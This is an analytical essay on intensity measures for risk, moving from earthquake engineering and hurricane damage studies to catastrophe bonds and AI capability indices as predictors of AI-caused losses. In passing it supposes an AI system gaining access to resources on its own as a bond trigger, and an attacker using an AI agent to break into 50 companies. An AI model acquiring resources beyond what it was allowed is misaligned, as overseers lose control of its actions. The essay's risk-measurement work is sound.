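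Most engineers have far fewer than 1,000 runs. When Rudman and colleagues used fewer than 700 motions, the most accurate combination became spectral acceleration with the bent line. With only 50 motions, the binned model was the least accurate of the five for Arias intensity, with an error 20 percent larger than the next worst. So for a study of ordinary size, the traditional tests picked the right measure for this building. In *Improving earthquake risk assessment by using richer hazard inputs*, a thesis that includes this study, Rudman (2026) concludes more generally that traditional practices can often still outperform newer ones.

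The binned model's success with large samples is less impressive than it looks because its bins and hazard curves came from the same simulations as the benchmark. Multiplying each bin's rate by its share of damaging motions and adding the results nearly repeats the benchmark's count of damaging motions, whichever measure is used to sort them. The match isn't exact, partly because the published formula counts every motion in a bin equally, although the sample contains too many large, nearby earthquakes. That may be why the duration and displacement measures did badly with all five models.

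The score is the largest gap in probability, so it also gives little weight to errors in the rate of serious damage, which is rare. If the true rate of a large drift is once in 2,000 years, an estimate of twice that rate is off by only 0.0005 in yearly probability. A much smaller relative error at a common, harmless drift could easily produce a larger gap. The ranking may therefore reflect accuracy for light shaking more than for the serious damage that matters most.

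Rudman and colleagues partly addressed this by extending the calculation to damage in two parts of the top story, a steel staircase and a wall partition. Spectral acceleration, Arias intensity and a measure of average ground velocity gave the most accurate rates overall. Peak ground acceleration overestimated the rate of every grade of damage to the staircase, even with the binned model. This error was not obvious from the drift results. All these results come from one simulated building at one invented site, and Rudman and colleagues caution that another building could favor a different combination.

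### When the choice of measure hardly matters

The binned model raises doubt about whether engineers need to test the measures at all. If the test motions occur in the same proportions as at the site, the final risk should be nearly the same whichever measure the engineer chooses.

An insufficient measure biases the risk estimate because the average over the engineer's records differs from the average over the site's earthquakes. If the records and the site's earthquakes have the same mix of all the properties that affect the building, the two averages agree and the bias disappears.

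This lets engineers work with imperfect measures, which are the only kind they have. Bradley and colleagues tried five measures on a ten-story concrete frame, and none was sufficient for all the drifts and floor accelerations. Baker, Lin and Haselton write in *Ground motion selection for performance-based engineering* that sufficiency never holds for any structure more complicated than a single weight on an elastic support.

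Lin, Haselton and Baker (2013), in *Conditional spectrum-based ground motion selection. Part I*, tested the argument on a model of a 20-story concrete building in Palo Alto, California. They measured intensity by spectral acceleration at four periods: the building's natural period of 2.6 seconds, two shorter periods at which it also vibrates, and a longer period of 5 seconds, because a damaged building sways more slowly. For each period they chose ten intensity levels and 40 recordings per level.

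They chose the recordings to match a conditional spectrum, which is the average and spread of the spectral accelerations that the site's earthquakes would produce at every other period, given the spectral acceleration at one period. Choosing recordings in this way so that they reproduce the site's hazard curves is called hazard-consistent selection.

| Yearly rate, per 10,000 years | 0.45 s | 0.85 s | 2.6 s | 5 s |
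|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift above 2 percent | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Floor acceleration above 0.5 *g* | 25.6 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 21.2 |
| Collapse | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Lin and colleagues consider these differences small. The drift with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years was also almost the same in all four cases, at 1.1 to 1.2 percent. Collapse rates agree less closely. The highest is 1.6 times the lowest, but most of that difference comes from the 0.45-second case, and the other three are within about 20 percent of each other. Lin and colleagues report consistent results for 11 more structures. They say that Bradley (2012) also found consistent results in *The seismic demand hazard and importance of the conditioning intensity measure*, using a more general method that can also match properties such as duration.

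The 0.45-second case shows how much the estimated collapse rate depends on the matching. Lin and colleagues first used a shortcut based on the average magnitude and distance instead of the full range. This understated how much the shaking varies at periods far from 0.45 seconds, so the set had too few recordings with strong motion at 5 seconds, which can make a tall building collapse. They found this shortage by comparing the recordings with the site's hazard curve at 5 seconds. They then widened the target spread by 10 percent and chose new recordings, which raised the estimated collapse rate and brought it closer to the others. The rates in the table include this correction. For floor acceleration, they had to widen the spread by 30 percent in the two cases with the longest periods.

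Cruder targets lead to larger errors. In a companion paper, Lin and colleagues (2013) found that using the uniform hazard spectrum, a common target, overestimates the risk because it represents shaking that is equally extreme at every period at once, which is rare in a real earthquake. Matching only the average of the conditional spectrum, and not its spread, underestimates the risk.

An engineer can match only the properties that are on the list. For example, Baker and colleagues matched spectral accelerations but not duration. In *Selection and scaling of ground motions for nonlinear response history analysis*, Kwong (2015) measured the resulting error for a simple yielding structure whose true risk was known from a separate benchmark. The estimated response was off by 1 percent at the design level and by 12 percent at a rarer level when the recordings matched the site's spectral accelerations.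 These figures come from one of four formulas for predicting ground motion, and two of the others gave almost no error.

Kwong also compared these recordings with a set scaled without matching. The matched set gave more accurate results at rare levels even though it needed larger scaling factors, so matching mattered more than the amount of scaling. The benchmark can also be used to detect missing properties, because if the motions match the site on every listed property and the risk is still wrong, the list omits something that affects the building.

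Matching records to a site's mix of earthquakes corrects for an insufficient measure only where the mix is the same. In the last section's example of magnitude 6 and 7 earthquakes, matched records would give the correct chance of exceeding the drift limit, 28 percent. At another site, where the two magnitudes contribute equally, the correct chance is 20 percent, and the damage model built for the first site would overstate it by two-fifths. A catastrophe model risks this error whenever it applies one damage function to every building of a type, regardless of location. With a sufficient measure, the same function would work at both sites.

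The choice of measure still has some effect when the records are matched. Lin and colleagues note that a good measure limits the harm from matching errors and reduces the number of simulations needed.

### Losing track of the extremes

The other challenge is that a measure might predict ordinary responses well but extreme ones badly. Grigoriu (2016) argues in *Do seismic intensity measures (IMs) measure up?* that spectral acceleration has this problem, because it describes how a simple elastic oscillator responds, while real structures are more complex and don't stay elastic under heavy shaking.

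The first example, only slightly more complicated than the elastic oscillator, is a single weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The resisting force is proportional to x + 3x³, where x is the displacement, so the cubic term adds 3 percent to the force at a displacement of 0.1 and quadruples the force at a displacement of 1. Under weak random shaking, the correlation between spectral acceleration and the largest displacement was almost 1. When Grigoriu made the shaking ten times stronger, the correlation fell to 0.81.

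Grigoriu then kept only the largest responses from the 10,000 simulations with strong shaking. The correlation was 0.64 among the top 1,200, 0.44 among the top 600 and 0.34 among the top 150.

Most of this fall would occur even if the measure worked equally well at every level. The 150 largest responses are close together in size, so ordinary scatter accounts for most of the differences among them. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.81 and constant scatter, keeping only the top 1.5 percent of one variable reduces the correlation to about 0.41, and keeping the top 6 percent reduces it to about 0.47. Grigoriu's figures of 0.34 and 0.44 are only a little lower. The drop from almost 1 to 0.81 is better evidence of a real loss because it involves no such selection.

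Grigoriu also cites a mathematical result that the extremes of two bell-curve variables become independent in the limit unless the variables are perfectly correlated. The most extreme responses therefore tend to come from shaking that is strong but not the strongest. The risk calculation in the last section already allows for this, because it counts the damage from moderate shaking that is unexpectedly harmful. But it assumes that the scatter has the same size and shape at every intensity, so it will understate the risk if the scatter grows once a building starts to yield.

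The next example is more like a building, because it yields and dissipates energy as it moves back and forth. Grigoriu found that its displacement was nearly independent of spectral acceleration, even for ordinary responses. However, all 500 motions represented the same event, a magnitude 5 earthquake 185 kilometers away, and differed only by chance. A risk estimate covers everything from faint tremors to severe shaking, so a measure that can't be used to rank 500 versions of one event may still be useful for distinguishing weak events from strong ones.

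Near-independence is hard to reconcile with Burton's results from real recordings, although the scatter for the 19-story building is closer to what Grigoriu would expect. Grigoriu's last example is an elastic structure that sways in two modes. Its response had correlations of only 0.64 and 0.45 with the spectral accelerations at the two periods. Using both accelerations reduced the scatter, but Grigoriu still considers it too large. Grigoriu proposes relating damage directly to the parameters of the process that generates the shaking, such as the earthquake's magnitude and distance, instead of to a number taken from the recording.

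The milder version of the warning also applies to more realistic models. In Rudman and colleagues' steel frame, the estimates started to diverge from the benchmark once the building yielded. The errors in Kwong's study were larger at the rarer level, and the estimates from the four periods in the 20-story building agreed less well for collapse than for floor acceleration. An engineer who wants the rate of collapse therefore needs to check the scatter among runs that come close to collapse, because a β fitted mostly to light damage may be too small.

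## Running the tests on loss records and on AI systems

An earthquake engineer can get more data by simulating a building's response to more recorded ground motions. Researchers who study the cost of whole disasters usually have only records of past events and their costs, so they have fewer cases and can't choose them. Anyone who tests an AI measure on real losses will be in the same position. Hurricanes are a good example of what the tests can still achieve with such data, because the United States has more than a century of records.

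### Central pressure against wind speed

The Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into Categories 1 to 5 by maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average wind anywhere in the storm, measured 10 meters above the ground. Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Surface Pressure a More Skillful Predictor of Normalized Hurricane Damage*, compared it with central pressure, the sea-level air pressure at the storm's center, which is lower in stronger storms. Their sample was 165 landfalls by 156 hurricanes in the continental United States from 1900 to 2018.

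The response variable was normalized damage, an estimate of what each hurricane would cost if it struck today, given changes in prices, population and wealth per person. Without this adjustment, old storms would look mild because there was less to destroy. The hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 would now cost about $236 billion. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) has since extended a record of this kind to 2022 with a revised method.

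The ten costliest landfalls account for 52 percent of the damage, so an ordinary correlation would depend mostly on a few storms. Klotzbach and colleagues used rank correlations instead, which compare the order of the storms by intensity with their order by damage. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly.

| Landfalls | Response | Central pressure | Maximum wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1900–2018 | Damage | 0.77 | 0.66 |
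| Texas to Florida, 1900–2018 | Damage | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Georgia to Maine, 1900–2018 | Damage | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| All, 2007–2018 (15 hurricanes) | Damage | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| All, 1988–2018 | Direct deaths | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Pressure correlated more strongly with damage than wind did in every row, and the difference was statistically significant everywhere except Texas to Florida. This comparison is close to an efficiency test. Squaring the correlations for the full sample shows that pressure accounts for 59 percent of the variation in damage ranks and wind for 44 percent, so the remaining scatter is about 15 percent smaller with pressure. This modest gain comes mainly from the coast north of Florida.

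The physical reason is storm size. Air pressure falls from the edge of a hurricane to its center, and it falls fastest where the wind is strongest. The total fall therefore depends on both the storm's width and the strength of its winds, whereas maximum wind describes a single point. Wide storms push more seawater ashore and spread wind and rain over a larger area. Among landfalls since 1988, storm size had a rank correlation of 0.60 with pressure and 0.41 with wind.

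Size matters most in the north because hurricanes tend to grow as they move away from the tropics. *A simple model for predicting tropical cyclone minimum central pressure* (2024) notes that weaker but larger storms are more common from Georgia to Maine. Sandy, in 2012, had winds of only 65 knots, which made it a Category 1 storm. Its pressure of 942 hectopascals was in the range the original version of the scale listed for Category 4, and the storm raised the water by more than 14 feet in parts of New York City. Neither measure takes into account that Sandy also struck the country's largest metropolitan area.

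These results also suggest that maximum wind is not sufficient. If it were, knowing a storm's size would not improve the prediction, but Klotzbach and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which wind and size together tracked losses better than either did alone. The regional split is further evidence, although some of wind's drop from 0.74 to 0.42 may come from a narrower range of wind speeds north of Florida, where only 6 of the 67 landfalls with Category 3 winds or higher occurred. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if wind predicts losses equally well everywhere.

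A full sufficiency test would fit a line for damage against each measure, then check the residuals against size, forward speed, rainfall and place of landfall. Pressure would probably also fail this test. Rain and inland flooding caused most of the damage from Harvey in 2017 and Florence in 2018, and a storm's rainfall is only weakly related to its intensity. Slow storms tend to drop more rain, so forward speed would probably still help predict damage once pressure was known.

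Wind is also harder to measure than pressure. For major hurricanes at landfall, the uncertainty is about 9.8 knots for wind and 3.6 hectopascals for pressure, equivalent to only 4 to 6 knots. Errors in a measure add scatter to the predictions, so measurement error may partly explain why wind predicted damage less well. A follow-up by the same group, *Characterizing Continental US Hurricane Risk* (2022), added integrated kinetic energy, which sums the energy of the wind across the whole storm. For landfalls from 1988 to 2021, its rank correlation with damage was 0.65, compared with 0.83 for pressure and 0.67 for wind, even though it includes storm size directly. Calculating it requires estimates of how far strong winds extend from the center, and for landfalling storms those can be off by about 20 percent.

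Klotzbach and colleagues left out another 32 landfalls, 29 of them before 1950, because the loss record had no damage figures for them. If most of those storms did little damage, the sample contains too few low-damage hurricanes.

### Building the same record for AI

Each part of the hurricane study has an AI counterpart.

| Part of the test | Hurricanes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One landfall | One episode in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm |
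| Intensity measure | Central pressure or maximum wind | A capability index, benchmark score or other candidate |
| Response | Damage, adjusted to today's population and wealth | Loss, adjusted to today's use of AI |
| Event characteristics | Size, forward speed, rainfall, place of landfall | Tools, computing budget, access, user skill, release date |
| Events with a shared origin | Two landfalls by one hurricane | Several settings of one base model |

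Deciding what counts as one event is the hardest part. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst can't estimate either without first specifying what could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with drug safety. Liver damage from a new drug is easy to count only because medicine spent more than a century developing standard terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems. AI has no equivalent, and many possible harms have never happened.

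The list of hurricane landfalls that Klotzbach and colleagues used counts two landfalls by the same storm separately if they are at least 100 miles apart. A record of AI losses needs a similar rule for what counts as one event. Suppose one attacker uses an AI agent to break into 50 companies in a weekend. The record could count this as one event or 50. One is better, because the 50 losses have the same attacker, the same system and probably the same software flaw. Analysts should settle the rule before they look at the losses, or they may choose a rule that favors their preferred measure.

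The response would normally be the logarithm of the loss in dollars. As with hurricanes, it needs an adjustment for exposure, since the same failure costs more when ten times as many companies depend on the system. Failed attempts raise another problem because a loss of zero has no logarithm. If analysts drop these attempts, the record will contain only those that caused harm, and the tests can't show whether a measure identifies systems that usually fail. One solution is to predict the chance of any loss first, and then the size of the loss when there is one.

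The event characteristics describe how someone used the system. Tools are what the system can operate, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a payment account. Its computing budget is how much computation the user pays for during the event, excluding training. Access covers the networks and data it can reach, and user skill covers what the person could have done alone. Release date stands in for things that change over time, such as how well companies defend themselves, but doesn't directly cause harm. If the residuals show a trend with release date, the list of characteristics is probably missing something.

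For harms that have not happened yet, Carpenter and colleagues propose using invented events. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In 2024, a federal program asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive cesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write AI scenarios in similar detail and a separate team of underwriters to assign probabilities and losses to them.

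An analyst could adapt this method to test an intensity measure by varying the system's capability or tools across scenarios. But the residual scatter would reflect the underwriters' judgments. If they all believed that capability drives losses, capability would look efficient whether or not they were right.

### Many settings, few models

AI researchers can produce many rows of data quickly by running one base model with different tools, instructions and budgets. These rows are not independent, because the model has the same training and weaknesses in every setting. If it does more harm than its capability score implies in one setting, it will probably do so in the others.

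Suppose that an analyst tests five base models in eight settings each, which gives 40 rows, and that the residuals of any two settings of the same model have a correlation of 0.8. Each model has one capability score. For estimating how the response changes with that score, the 40 rows are worth about

40 / (1 + 7 × 0.8) ≈ 6

independent ones. The true standard error of the slope is then about 2.6 times what an ordinary calculation gives. A slope that appears to be three standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be chance, is really only 1.2 standard errors away.

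Hurricane researchers can almost ignore this issue because only nine storms in the sample contributed a second landfall, but in AI data it could affect nearly every row. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to models that developers have adapted from a common ancestor. An analyst who wants to check predictions on fresh data should therefore hold back a whole base model, with all its settings, instead of a random selection of rows.

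Testing each model in more than one setting is still useful for checking sufficiency. If the same model does more harm with tools than without them, its capability score can't explain the difference, because the score hasn't changed. Testing five models with and without tools may reveal more about whether tools matter than testing ten models in one setting each.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the tests could mislead. Suppose that the natural logarithm of the loss from an AI system is

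y = 1 + 0.5x + 1.2t

where x is a capability score from 1 to 4, and t is 1 if the system has tools and 0 if it doesn't. At any level of capability, having tools multiplies the loss by about 3.3. The formula has no random scatter, so anyone who knows both x and t can predict the loss exactly. The analyst, however, tries to predict it from x alone.

| Capability score | Log loss without tools | Log loss with tools | Line fitted to all eight systems | Line fitted to the four shaded by history |
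|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.60 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.60 | 4.32 |

In the first case, the analyst has data on all eight systems. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and a β of 0.69. Every system with tools lies 0.6 above the line and every system without them lies 0.6 below it, so the residual test would show the flaw.

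The flaw matters if the mix of systems changes, and more data of the same kind would not fix it. For a fleet of systems that all have a capability of 4 and all have tools, the line predicts a log loss of 3.6. The correct figure is 4.2, so the predicted loss is too low by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8.

In the second case, developers have given tools only to their stronger systems. The analyst has four systems. Those with scores of 1 and 2 lack tools, and those with scores of 3 and 4 have them. As the last column of the table shows, the slope rises to 0.98, because it now includes most of the effect of the tools, and β falls to 0.38. The capability score now looks much better by the traditional criteria. It is more efficient, and the steeper slope also makes it more practical and proficient.

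But the line is now wrong for any system that breaks the pattern. For a system with a score of 4 and no tools, it predicts 4.32 instead of the correct 3.0, which overstates the loss 3.7-fold. For a system with a score of 1 and tools, it understates the loss by the same factor. The second error is more dangerous because people may start connecting cheap, weak models to tools after seeing what strong models can do with them.

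The residual test is little help here. After the fit, systems with tools lie on average only 0.24 above those without them, although the true effect is 1.2. The p-value is about 0.55, so the measure easily passes the test. When two characteristics rise together, the first fitted line absorbs the effect of both, leaving little in the residuals.

Fitting capability and tools together would give the right answer in this example because the data contain no noise. With noise, the analyst would need about five times as many systems to estimate the effect of tools as precisely as if half the systems at every capability level had them. Running the strong models without tools and the weak ones with them would take less work than adding that many systems, even if nobody uses the models that way.

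The second line predicts well, but only while the mix of systems stays the same. For a system with a score of 4 and tools, it is off by only 13 percent. Hazard-consistent selection gives an earthquake engineer the same kind of protection. AI is a difficult case because capability, tools, budgets and the number of users have tended to increase together with each release.

### When a payment depends on the measure

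A poor intensity measure has a direct cost when a contract's payout depends on it, as with some catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money that a special-purpose company holds as collateral, and the sponsor, usually an insurer or a government, pays them a regular return. If a specified disaster occurs, the sponsor receives some or all of the collateral. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

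Under a parametric trigger, the payment depends on a physical measurement of the event, regardless of the damage. Ery and Koch (2026) explain in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* that investors can check the measurement themselves, the payment is quick, and the sponsor can't inflate it. The disadvantage is basis risk, the risk that the payment won't match the loss. A bond that pays on the sponsor's actual losses has the least basis risk, but investors have to trust the sponsor's accounts.

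Jamaica has experienced both outcomes with the same bond, which covered up to $150 million and paid based on a hurricane's central pressure. The contract divided the island and nearby sea into 19 areas, each with its own pressure threshold. Hurricane Beryl crossed six of them in July 2024, but its pressure did not fall low enough in any to trigger a payout, according to an investor note quoted by Insurance Journal (2024). Jamaica received nothing, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) reports that Hurricane Melissa was strong enough for a full payout in October 2025, which the calculation agent confirmed nine days after landfall.

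Artemis, a news site for the catastrophe bond market, reported at the time that Beryl's central pressure was 959 millibars as it passed the coast. That would just qualify as a major hurricane on the pressure scale that Klotzbach and colleagues propose. The bond required a stronger storm because Jamaica had bought it to cover only the rarest and most severe events, while other funds were meant to cover lesser storms. The missing payment was therefore partly by design. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) quotes George Richardson of the World Bank as saying that lower thresholds would make such bonds pay more often, which would make them less attractive to investors.

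The residual scatter, β, shows how far a bond's payment can differ from the loss. Suppose that the bond pays the typical loss for the intensity measured, and that log losses follow a bell curve around it. The loss is then more than twice the payment in about 1 event in 100 if β is 0.3, and in about 1 event in 6 if β is 0.69. A sponsor can't rely on overpayments and underpayments averaging out, because a bond lasts a few years and may pay only once. Insufficiency is worse for some sponsors, because their errors all go the same way. If the bond used the first line in the invented example, a company whose systems all had tools would receive too little every time.

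A better trigger can reduce the scatter. Ery and Koch tested several on the insured losses from 20 German windstorms. The simplest added up the wind speeds from all the postal zones. Another gave more weight to zones with more insured property. A third used only the highest wind speed in any zone, raised to a power, and the total value of insured property. These three accounted for 69 to 74 percent of the variation in losses. A fourth raised each zone's wind speed to the power of 7.8, multiplied it by the value of the insured property there and added up the results. It accounted for 93 percent, which cuts the remaining scatter roughly in half. Some of that gain may come from fitting the exponent to the same 20 storms, though the exponent stayed between 7.6 and 8.1 when Ery and Koch left out two storms at a time.

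Even the fuller trigger greatly underestimated the loss from Friederike, whose winds may have affected more of the country, and greatly overestimated the loss from Xavier, which crossed Germany unusually fast. Storm size and forward speed are event characteristics that the trigger leaves out, so these two residuals suggest that it isn't sufficient.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose similar bonds for AI catastrophes, sponsored by AI developers, and consider three triggers. Court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A total of AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's incentive to be careful. A parametric trigger could pay if, for example, an AI system gained access on its own to more than a set amount of resources. This would be fast, but someone would have to show that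 the chosen event reliably indicates a catastrophe. As a compromise, they suggest that a parametric trigger could move the money into escrow until a court confirms liability.

The proposal also needs a second measure, a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent safety assessments, to set how much each developer pays, so that safer companies pay less. If that index is insufficient, some developers will pay too little. For instance, if it left out a system's tools, a developer would pay the same for a chatbot as for an agent with access to bank accounts.

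According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because no one has yet found a trigger that the market accepts. The obvious candidates are an outage at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model, but these may not correspond closely to insured losses. A long outage can cause small losses if customers have a backup, and a subtle error can cause large losses without any outage. Developers also control some of these events, unlike a hurricane's pressure. A company might withdraw a model sooner if it would receive money for doing so, or later if it feared higher payments. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so a bond can't replace underwriting and auditing.

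The uncertainty would make the bonds expensive. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the collateral per year and a yearly cost to developers of 10 to 14 percent, which is five to seven times the expected loss. Jamaica's 2026 bond has a modeled expected loss of 2.48 percent and pays investors a margin of 6.75 percent, or 2.7 times the expected loss. If five AI developers spent a total of $50 million a year, the AI bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. At Jamaica's ratio of margin to expected loss, the same money would buy about $920 million.

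## General capability indices

A capability index is the broadest of the candidate intensity measures for AI and one of the easiest to obtain. Because it draws on many benchmarks, an analyst can use it to compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same test. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and weak models get nearly everything wrong on a new one, so scores on a single benchmark don't distinguish between models for long.

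### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model *m* an ability C_m and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b, both on the same scale, and predict the model's score as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the models would score 23 and 88 percent.

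Ho and colleagues estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to each other. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another model has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark puts both models on the same scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous references, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

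The calculation uses no release dates, yet the abilities of the leading models rise steadily, by about 0.55 units per year. The index accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the log length of tasks that models can complete, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their residuals show that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Knowing the developer therefore still helps predict some scores once the index is known, which is a small failure of sufficiency. Epoch AI's own breakdown of the index shows a similar pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails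 it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

### Predicting a held-out benchmark

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to applying both tests to AI data. Zhu started with 548 entries from a public leaderboard, each of them one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to keep, and the main tests use the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu kept only one entry per base model, 89 remained, so repeated settings of the same model are a much smaller problem here than they could be in a record of AI losses.

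The responses are scores on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare models' output on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done at the command line. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools and follow an organization's rules while dealing with a simulated customer.

Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Zhu also divided the models into five groups and predicted each group's scores with a formula fitted to the other four, so no model's score was used to predict itself. Zhu's index is the average of the eleven scores on a common scale, which makes it simpler than Epoch AI's.

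Zhu compared the average with a description based on three factors. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden scores that would explain why benchmark results rise and fall together. Zhu's three factors correspond roughly to practical work with tools, academic knowledge and hard reasoning in physics. Describing a model by three numbers is like describing an earthquake by its spectral acceleration at several periods.

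| Predictors | Held-out variation explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| Three factors and other facts about the model | 80% | 0.44 |

The typical error corresponds to β. The average is more efficient than timing and scale, with an error 36 percent smaller, and the three factors reduce the error by another 9 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the scatter-ratio calculation from the Van Nuys hotel gives the average an advantage of 0.64 bits over timing and scale. The three factors add 0.13 bits, almost the same as the 0.14 bits that engineers gained on the 30 hotel recordings by pairing spectral accelerations at two periods.

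That last gain is also evidence that the average isn't sufficient. If it were, a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses would add nothing once the average was known. Zhu found that the three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95 percent interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was similar on the other eight benchmarks, with a mean of 0.048, so the average misses something that isn't specific to paid work.

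Adding other facts about the model to the three factors brought no further improvement, so the factors pass the closest thing the study has to the engineers' check against magnitude and distance. Zhu did not try adding those facts to the average, so there is no equivalent result for a single index. The leaderboard's operator runs every model in the same software setup, which makes the scores comparable but means the study can't show whether tools, access or user skill would matter.

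The advantage of the three factors also depends on the prediction method. The 0.037 comes from ridge regression, a straight-line fit that discourages large coefficients. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, the three factors did far worse than the average, raising the mean squared error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

Zhu gives more weight to the straight-line methods because they predicted better in both cases. A tree divides the models using one number at a time, so 96 models were probably too few for the tree methods to learn how to combine three numbers that the average has already combined. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the factors contain less information. It still matters in practice because the best measure depends on the damage model, as it did for Rudman and colleagues' steel building.

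The bigger limitation is that the response is another benchmark, not harm. The predictors also include benchmarks closely related to the response. When Zhu holds out Terminal-Bench, the other eleven still include Terminal-Bench Hard and the three remaining economic benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that holding out all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test. The 77 percent is a bit like the accuracy of predicting one seismometer's reading from the average of eleven others nearby. Close agreement would mean that the instruments measure something in common, but an engineer couldn't tell from it how many buildings will be damaged.

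### The effect of release date

Release timing and scale do as well as they do because scores on nearly all benchmarks have risen together over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. An index therefore partly reflects when a model was released. This could mislead anyone who tests the index against losses, because AI systems have also gained users and connected tools over the same years.

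A straight-line fit gives Zhu's first factor a correlation of 0.69 with release date. If the logarithm of losses had the same correlation with release date, and nothing else connected it to the factor, the correlation between the two would be 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.48. The factor would then appear to explain 23 percent of the variation in the logarithm of losses. Any other quantity with the same correlation with release date would appear to explain as much, even if it were unrelated to AI.

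Zhu tried to remove the trend by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeating the factor analysis on the residuals. The first factor then explained 59.6 percent of the benchmarks' common variation, down from 74.5 percent. The 95 percent interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Because newer models are more capable, the adjustment also removes some of the capability differences an analyst wants to measure.

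The average must reflect more than the passage of time, because it explains 77 percent of the held-out variation, while timing and scale explain 46 percent. But it's unclear how much of its relationship with losses would remain after accounting for timing and scale.

One solution is to compare models released at about the same time, which Zhu recommends to buyers. But models of the same age tend to have similar scores. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or around four months of progress. Over such a narrow range, even a good measure would explain little of the variation in losses. It would be better to compare old and new models under the same conditions at the same time. Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't provide this comparison. Loss records might, because some companies keep using older models after better ones come out.

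### Two models with nearly the same score

Performance on real work is a step closer to real consequences than a benchmark score is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The two models in the title are roughly tied for the highest score on Epoch AI's index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

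The percentages show how much of a grading checklist a model's work satisfied. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the checklist contains the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work on tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

Since the index predicts about the same work score for both models, the 17-point gap between their scores gives a rough idea of the residual scatter. It gives an estimated standard deviation of 17/√2, or about 12 points. But the 95 percent interval for an estimate from one pair starts at about 5 points and extends far beyond the 100-point scale. The pair is evidence that the index isn't efficient enough to keep the scatter to a point or two, but it can't show whether the true figure is 6 points or 30. Some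 of the gap may also come from the grading or the choice of tasks.

An earlier pair of models, also close on the index, suggests less scatter. In October, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent, though that round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Combining the two pairs lowers the estimated scatter to 8.5 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 53. That interval is too narrow because the later models are successors to the earlier ones, so the pairs are not fully independent.

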